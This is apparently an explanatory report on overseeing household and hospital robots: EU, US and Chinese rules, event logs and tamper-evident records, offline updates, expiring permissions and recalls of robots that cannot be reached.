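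This is progress on moving a skill to an unfamiliar place, but 44% of the attempts failed. If each chore had a 56% chance of success, independently of the others, the robot would finish all three on about 18% of days. A failed attempt could leave a towel on the floor, and someone with poor eyesight could trip on it. The figures come from the company and have not been independently peer reviewed. They measure whether the robot finished the job, not the rate of collisions, falls or near misses.

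There is almost no public evidence about months of unsupervised use of household humanoids. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reports that 1X plans to supply its first private customers by the end of the year and expand to other countries from 2027. Eide and Holt describe NEO as already shipping, but even if a few homes have one, they cannot yet have used it for long. Research on humanoids in everyday life also focuses on other questions. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, with less attention to cybersecurity, standards and social effects.

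Records from hospitals cannot substitute for evidence from homes. Eide and Holt, whose company promotes its own approval scheme, propose that permission earned in an institution should never carry over to a private household. This is reasonable because a hospital has staff on duty all night, while a home may have a sleeping child.

One proposal is that an institution should supervise a robot for at least 400 hours at the site before letting it work with less supervision, with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours caused by the robot's own behaviour. However, 400 hours is too short to show that the rate is that low. Even if nobody had to intervene in that time, the true rate could be as high as 0.75 per 100 hours at 95% confidence. Showing that it was below 0.25 would take about 1,200 hours without an intervention, or ten months for a family that watched its robot for four hours a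 day.

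## Laws, on-board records and updates

Few families will watch a robot for ten months before trusting it, so most buyers depend on what the law requires of the manufacturer. From 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive. It covers what a robot does when its connection fails, who can supervise it and what it must record. EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU* explains that the regulation, unlike the directive, takes effect without national legislation. Robots already placed on the market under the directive may stay on sale, so many sites will for years have robots made under each set of rules.

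Under the regulation, losing or regaining a network connection must not lead to a hazardous situation. The robot must not start unexpectedly, drop what it is holding or ignore a stop command it has already received. An autonomous mobile robot must also perform its safety functions by itself, even while someone is giving it orders remotely. The earlier version of Digit that fell when it lost contact with an external safety controller would probably have failed both requirements.

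Other provisions are consistent with the experiments on supervisors. Manufacturers must avoid designs that require long periods of concentrated watching. Where relevant, a robot whose behaviour evolves must also communicate to operators what it is going to do and why. The rule on restarting is weaker than the accident records would justify, because it lets a machine in automatic mode resume by itself after a stop if this creates no hazard. The manufacturer judges whether it does long before anyone is under the machine clearing a jam.

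### Whether a local link counts as supervision

The regulation calls a mobile machine autonomous if it has a mode in which it performs all its essential safety functions without an operator's constant involvement. This includes a delivery cart or a walking humanoid, but not an arm bolted to the floor. "Where relevant", such a machine needs a supervisory function that lets a person receive information and alerts remotely and order the machine only to stop, start or move to a safe position. These orders may work only while the person can see the machine and its working area, directly or indirectly, and the machine's protective devices are operational. If the supervisory function is not active, the machine "shall not be able to operate".

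The definition includes the phrase "remote non permanent surveillance", so the supervisor does not have to watch all the time. It does not mention the internet, so a local link should be enough if it carries everything the regulation requires, including a complete and accurate view of the robot's operation, movement and position. The table applies this reading, which no court has yet tested, to a robot that needs the function.

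| Connection | Does it meet the requirement? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Internet connection to a remote control room | Yes, if the supervisor gets the full view and alerts | The robot has to stop when the connection fails, unless a local screen takes over |
| Local link to a screen or handset on site | Probably | The robot can work without the internet |
| Local link that carries only a stop signal | No, because the supervisor receives no information | The robot may not operate autonomously |
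| No link | No | The robot may not operate autonomously |

If Moxi 2.0 needed a supervisory function in a European hospital, it could not simply continue alone through a corridor without Wi-Fi, even though its maker says it can finish a task without Wi-Fi. The simplest solution for such a corridor may be a handset that communicates directly with the robot by radio.

The text doesn't specify how long a connection may drop before the function counts as inactive. If the limit were half a second, a robot might stop every time it switched access points. With a limit of ten minutes, it could travel 300 metres at half a metre a second with nobody able to stop it remotely. Manufacturers need a standard or official guidance on how long the limit should be.

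The words "where relevant" are also open to dispute. A manufacturer could claim that a robot inside a fence does not need remote supervision, since the regulation accepts an enclosed zone as protection. That claim would be harder to defend for a robot that passes patients and visitors.

The EU Machinery Regulation may not apply to many home robots. It excludes household appliances for domestic use when they fall under the EU directives on low-voltage or radio equipment, but it does not settle whether a humanoid that folds laundry is a household appliance. If it is, its Wi-Fi would bring it under the radio directive and so exclude it from the Machinery Regulation.

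Apart from its charger, a robot with no radio and a battery below 75 volts would fall under neither directive. On a literal reading, the Machinery Regulation would then apply, and the rule on supervision could prevent the robot from operating. Legislators are very unlikely to have intended the strictest rule to apply to the robot that shares the least data.

### Outside assessment of learned safety components

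Most manufacturers may assess their own robots, but they need an outside body if a safety component, or a safety system built into the machine, has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". That body can examine the design, approve the manufacturer's quality system or check each machine.

Whether an outside body must assess the learned software depends on what the software does. A camera model that detects people and triggers a protective stop, as in Digit 5, performs a safety function. A vision-language-action (VLA) model that moves the arms normally does not, so its manufacturer could assess it without an outside body, even though the model might create a hazard by putting bleach above food. If a system that needs outside assessment is built into the machine, the outside body examines only that system.

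The meaning of "self-evolving" is also unclear. The certification company Intertek (2025) points out that the regulation contains no explicit technical definition, and warns that the term covers much more than many technologists would assume. If the term instead has its everyday meaning, a manufacturer could avoid the requirement by freezing the model before sale, because a model that no longer learns does not evolve in that sense.

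This uncertainty matters less for devices designed to detect people, because the regulation lists them separately. Their manufacturers may do their own assessment only if they follow harmonised standards, European standards that the EU has officially recognised for this purpose. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that harmonised standards covering AI under the regulation are not yet available. The manufacturer of a person detector based on machine learning would therefore probably need an outside body to do the assessment, however the courts interpret "self-evolving".

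### The AI Act after the Omnibus

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets further duties for high-risk AI systems, a category that can include safety components of machines. Three of its articles bear directly on oversight:

- **Article 12** requires systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, as the European Commission's *Article 12* sets out. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after sale and in use.
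- **Article 14** requires a design that people can oversee effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, override it and bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure.
- **Article 26** addresses deployers, meaning organisations and professionals that use a system. They must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

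None of this requires an internet connection. A trained ward nurse with a working stop button could perform much of the oversight that Article 14 describes. But a family using a robot privately is not a deployer, so nobody at home has the duties in Article 26.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these three articles without changing their wording. It also changed how the AI Act applies to machinery.

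| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for uses it lists individually, such as some systems for managing workers |
| 2 August 2028 | The same rules for AI in certain regulated products, including medical devices |
| By 2 August 2028 | New AI requirements inside the Machinery Regulation |

Articles 12, 14 and 26 will therefore not apply directly to a robot whose AI is high-risk only because it is machinery or a safety component of machinery. The European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the relevant parts of the AI Act. EUROGIP explains that, in principle, this spares manufacturers from assessing the same component under two laws, but that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

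The list of provisions the Commission must reflect includes Articles 12 and 14 but not Article 26. The new rules may therefore require manufacturers to build robots that people can oversee without requiring factories to appoint a trained person to oversee them. General EU workplace safety law partly fills this gap by requiring employers to train workers in the equipment they use. Stating the duty to appoint a trained person explicitly would still be sensible, because the experiments on supervisors suggest that a stop button achieves little if nobody has the time, practice or authority to press it.

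### American and Chinese rules

The United States has no comparable federal law on robots. OSHA has no robot-specific standard and relies on general rules about guarding machines, locking out power and keeping workplaces free of serious recognised hazards. An American employer that controls the hazards can therefore use an offline mobile robot, whereas the same robot in Europe might need a link to a supervisor. Companies that learn of a defect in a consumer product that could cause serious injury must report it promptly to the Consumer Product Safety Commission.

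China has moved faster on humanoid robots. Its national standards for them take effect in April 2027, but the speed limit near people is only a recommendation. Such a limit would help with offline robots because they can enforce it without a connection. China also requires companies to recall defective consumer goods. Neither country appears to have a general rule requiring an autonomous mobile robot to stop whenever its link to a supervisor is inactive.

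The European rule favours a robot that stops needlessly over one that works where nobody can see it. American law largely leaves that choice to the employer, who knows the building but may be under pressure to keep production moving.

### What the law makes a robot record

The European Union's Machinery Regulation imposes three separate record-keeping duties. The resulting records would give investigators a partial event log, even if the robot never connects to the internet.

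| Record | How long | Which machines |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions, and versions of safety software installed after sale | Five years after the software is installed | Machines in general |
| Data on how software-based safety systems reached their decisions | One year after collection | Machines with self-evolving behaviour that can work with some autonomy |
| Evidence of changes to software or its configuration | No period given | Machines in general |

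The robot must also be able to show at any time, in an easily accessible form, which safety software it has installed. For an offline robot, this should mean a screen or a port on the machine, because nobody could open a page in the manufacturer's cloud during an outage.

These duties leave out much of what an investigator would want to know. The one-year record covers the safety system's decisions, so a VLA's choice of the wrong medicine bottle might not be in it. The five-year and one-year records are only for showing an authority, on request, that the machine meets the regulation. An injured patient could not use these provisions to demand a copy, though a court might order one under other law.

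### How to build an event log

For each task, the robot's event log should store the instruction, the plan, the reasoning model's decision, the commands from the VLA and any change made by a safety filter. It should also record motor readings, the distance to the nearest person, alarms, stops and the state of every link. If the VLA uses random numbers to generate movements, the log should include their starting value, because an investigator could not reproduce the output without it.

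*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough when people and AI work together, because failures also arise in how people delegate tasks and oversee them. If a nurse approves a delivery to the wrong patient, a log that contains only "approved" cannot show whether her screen displayed the patient's name. The robot should record what it asked, what it displayed, who answered and how long the answer took.

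Continuous measurements take up more space than decisions. Suppose the robot records 100 signals, such as joint positions and motor currents, 100 times a second at 4 bytes each:

100 × 100 × 4 = 40,000 bytes a second

This comes to about 3.5 gigabytes a day. The table compares it with a camera that produces 4 megabits of compressed video a second and with 2,000 decision records of 2 kilobytes each.

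| Data | One day | One year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 signals, continuously | 3.5 GB | 1.26 TB |
| One camera, continuously | 43 GB | 15.8 TB |
| 2,000 decision records a day | 4 MB | 1.5 GB |

A robot can easily keep a record of its decisions for a year, but keeping a year of continuous video would be expensive and, in a home, a serious intrusion on privacy. Robots therefore usually record video to a ring buffer, which overwrites its oldest data when full. When an alarm or stop occurs, the robot moves the video from the 60 seconds before and the 30 seconds after to a protected area.

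With one camera, each such clip takes up about 49 megabytes. The hospital robot in the earlier example, with 23.2 alarms a day, would produce about 410 gigabytes of clips a year. A one-terabyte drive could hold a year of these clips, the year's decision records and the last 30 days of continuous signals.

A robot that smoothly delivers the wrong medicine sets off no alarm, so alarms should not be the only trigger for saving a recording. Staff also need a button marked "keep this recording" and enough time to press it before the robot overwrites the data. When the protected storage fills up, the robot should first delete clips that staff have marked as false alarms.

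### Clocks, signatures and cables

Without a network, a robot's clock slowly drifts. An ordinary quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million gains or loses 1.7 seconds a day, or 52 seconds in a month. This drift would make it hard to match the robot's log with a hospital's door records or a security camera. A site can correct the clock over a local link. If there is no link, whoever retrieves the log should photograph the robot's clock next to an accurate one, so that investigators can calculate the difference.

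The computers inside the robot also have to agree on the time. If the camera's clock is 0.1 seconds ahead of the motor controller's and the robot is moving at 1 metre a second, its logged position at the time of a picture will be wrong by 10 centimetres. An investigator might then wrongly conclude that the robot braked before it detected a person. One internal clock should therefore time every record, and a counter that only goes up should preserve the order of the records if the clock resets.

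Somebody with a stake in an investigation might alter a log or a software update, so both need protection that reveals changes. For a log, it can work in four steps:

1. The robot calculates a hash of each record, a short code that changes if anyone changes the record. It includes the previous record's hash in the calculation, which links all the records in a chain.
2. Every few minutes, a security chip signs the latest hash with a secret key that never leaves the chip.
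3. When the robot docks, it copies the signed hash to a device that somebody else controls, such as a hospital server.
4. An investigator later recalculates the chain. If a record is different or missing, the result no longer matches the copied hash.

A hash is typically only 32 bytes long, so a robot in a home with no local link could display it as a code for the owner to photograph. The copy protects only the records made before it, so a robot that docks once a day could lose its last few hours of records and the rest would still match the copy. The signature also doesn't prove that a measurement was correct, because the chip will sign a reading even if the sensor is dirty.

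After an accident, someone should copy the log by cable before restarting the robot or installing an update. The port should be read-only and work from an outside power supply, since the robot's battery may be flat or damaged. The manufacturer should also publish the file format. If only its own engineers can decode the log, a hospital has to rely on the company whose product may have caused the injury.

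### The ethical black box

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, researchers at British universities, proposed fitting robots with an "ethical black box". Like an aircraft's flight data recorder, it would continuously record sensor data and relevant information about the robot's internal state. They argued that investigators would need it to find out how and why a robot caused an accident.

Consider an invented case in which a home robot knocks over an elderly man while the internet is down. Its log might contain this sequence:

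| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14:03:10.0 | Reasoning model calls the VLA: "bring the cup" |
| 14:03:12.2 | Camera image used for the next plan; no person in view |
| 14:03:12.4 | VLA plans 2.5 seconds of movement |
| 14:03:13.6 | Laser scanner detects an object at 0.4 metres |
| 14:03:13.7 | Safety controller orders a stop |
| 14:03:14.2 | Contact |
| 14:03:14.6 | Robot stands still |

Investigators could conclude that the man entered after the VLA had taken its last picture, that the scanner worked and that the robot took 0.9 seconds to stop when ordered. The obvious remedies would be a lower speed or a scanner that detects people from further away, and retraining the VLA would help little. If the last picture had shown the man, investigators could rerun the same software on the same inputs to see whether it repeated the mistake.

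Investigators would still not know from the log why the network had produced that movement, since nobody can read the reason from its parameters. The log might also miss causes outside the robot. In the 1984 die-casting death, a black box could have shown that the machine moved as programmed, but probably not that the worker had left the power on without a padlock. Investigators would still need to interview witnesses, check maintenance records and inspect the room.

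Flight recorders are useful partly because independent accident investigators have legal access to them and publish what they find. No equivalent system covers robots in hospitals, factories and homes, so each manufacturer may learn from its own accidents while others repeat them.

### Updates and commands without the internet

An offline robot can receive updates by cable or from a storage device. The manufacturer signs the update with a secret key, and the robot checks the signature with a matching public key that it has carried since it left the factory. A typical installation would go as follows:

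1. A member of staff downloads the update on another computer and copies it to a storage device.
2. The robot checks the signature, the model it is meant for and the version number. It rejects anything older than the software it already has.
3. It installs the update in a spare part of its memory and keeps the old version.
4. It restarts with its motors off and tests itself. If the test fails, it returns to the old version.
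5. Someone tests the stop button and the protective stop, then allows the robot to work.

The signature on an update proves that it comes from the manufacturer and was not changed on the way, but not that the new software is safer. A new vision-language-action model (VLA) may make a failure detector's threshold wrong, so the site should recalibrate the detector and repeat its test instructions before relying on the detector or the new model.

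Under the Machinery Regulation, owners who install software from another source risk being treated as the robot's manufacturer if the change is a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the original manufacturer did not plan it, it creates or increases a risk, and it makes certain new protective measures necessary. A hospital that wants to add an open reasoning model to its robot should first check whether the change meets these conditions. A private person who modifies a robot for their own use does not become a manufacturer.

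Commands also need protection. The robot has to recognise authorised people without checking with a remote server, which it can do using a badge, a code or a paired handset. The regulation requires remote-controlled machines to respond only to the control units meant for them. Anyone, including a visitor without a badge, should be able to press the emergency stop button, but restarting the robot or changing its task should require authorisation.

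Withdrawing access is the difficult part when a robot is offline. If a nurse leaves her job on Monday and the robot last received the staff list on Sunday, it will still accept her badge. The hospital could limit the problem to a few hours by issuing badges that expire after each shift. This requires a badge machine on site and a robot clock that is roughly right.

### Permissions that expire

The robot itself could also hold a signed permission to work for a set period and stop accepting tasks unless someone renews the permission by cable, storage device or local link. This would eventually stop a defective robot that the manufacturer could not reach, but it would also stop a sound robot whose owner was ill, on holiday or cut off by a flood.

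A shorter permission stops a defective robot sooner but leaves staff less time to correct a missed renewal. For example, if staff renew a 45-day permission every 30 days, they have 15 days to correct a missed renewal. If the manufacturer discovers a dangerous defect and refuses further renewals, the robot can keep working for another 15 to 45 days, or 30 on average.

In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 offline robots, each renewed 12 times a year, staff might miss one renewal in 100 by more than the margin, causing 120 needless stops a year. If a serious recall happened once every five years and 300 owners did not respond to it, expiry would stop their 300 defective robots but cause about 600 needless stops over the same period. This is acceptable for linen carts, because a porter can push the linen instead, but it would be a poor choice for a robot that helps a paralysed person out of bed,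 unless the defect could kill.

Permissions should therefore expire separately for each function. A home robot might lose permission to use the stove after 30 days and to carry heavy objects after 60, but keep the ability to call for help. Releasing the wheels, lowering a load and opening a medicine drawer should never require a valid permission. Expiry should block new tasks but let the robot finish its current one, because a robot that stops while supporting someone on the stairs could injure them.

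Counting hours of operation instead of days would avoid dependence on a clock, and a permission would not run down while the robot sat unused over the summer. However, a robot that worked one hour a week could then keep a 200-hour permission for almost four years. Using both limits, with warnings on the robot's screen two weeks before either runs out, would be more reliable.

No published trial seems to have compared robots with and without expiring permissions. The case for expiry is reasonably good for high-risk functions in staffed buildings, where someone can renew the permission and do the work by hand in the meantime. The case is weak for people who live alone and depend on the robot every day.

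### Recalling a robot nobody can reach

Under the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer that has reason to believe its robot does not comply must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it, as appropriate. If the robot presents a risk, the manufacturer must also inform the national authorities. It could disable a dangerous function on connected robots within minutes, but it has to find the owners of offline robots first.

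The regulation only partly helps with tracing robots. Each robot must carry a model name and a serial number or other identification. Manufacturers, importers and distributors must be able to name the companies they bought from and sold to for ten years. But the rule does not require the last dealer to record which hospital or family bought the robot, and resale makes tracing even harder.

EU consumer safety law also requires companies to notify affected customers directly where they can identify them, so registering a robot at purchase is worthwhile even if the owner never intends to connect it. Registration needs only a postal address or phone number and reveals nothing about what happens in the home. An owner's phone could also collect signed safety notices and pass them to the robot over a local link, without giving it internet access.

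A robot could show on its screen when it last received safety information. With a message such as "Last checked 94 days ago", a nurse or visiting relative could see how long it has been, which a green light would not show. In a hospital, one named person should check for safety notices every month and keep a list of every robot's location, including any stored since the last trial.

### What a certificate proves

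The CE mark on a robot means its manufacturer declares that it meets the applicable EU requirements. For most machines, the manufacturer assesses this itself. If an outside body takes part, the mark is stronger evidence that somebody competent has examined the design. In either case, the mark does not show how many people similar robots have injured.

A robot can also comply fully with the regulation and still pose a considerable risk. If the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet every objective, the regulation requires the machine to come as close as possible. A robot may therefore comply despite falling short of an objective, because nobody yet knows how to make it safer. Records are limited evidence too, since a complete event log shows only that the recorder worked, and a training certificate shows only that a supervisor attended the course.

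Independent schemes such as Eide and Holt's ARC could add checks that the law leaves out, including whether a robot declines tasks when it should. But there is no evidence yet that robots approved this way injure fewer people. Any certificate for an offline robot should name the exact software version, because an update could invalidate the tests behind it.

It will take a long time to find out whether the new laws reduce deaths. Layne's count of American deaths averages about 1.6 a year. If a law halved that rate immediately and the number of robots stayed the same, researchers would need about eight years of records for a slightly better than even chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Severe injuries are more common, so researchers could detect a similar change in their rate sooner.

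The Machinery Regulation requires EU countries to supply data on accidents and serious near misses for certain categories of machinery every five years. Those counts would be more useful alongside the hours robots worked, which existing accident records lack. An event log already contains those hours, and an owner could report them once a year without sharing any images.
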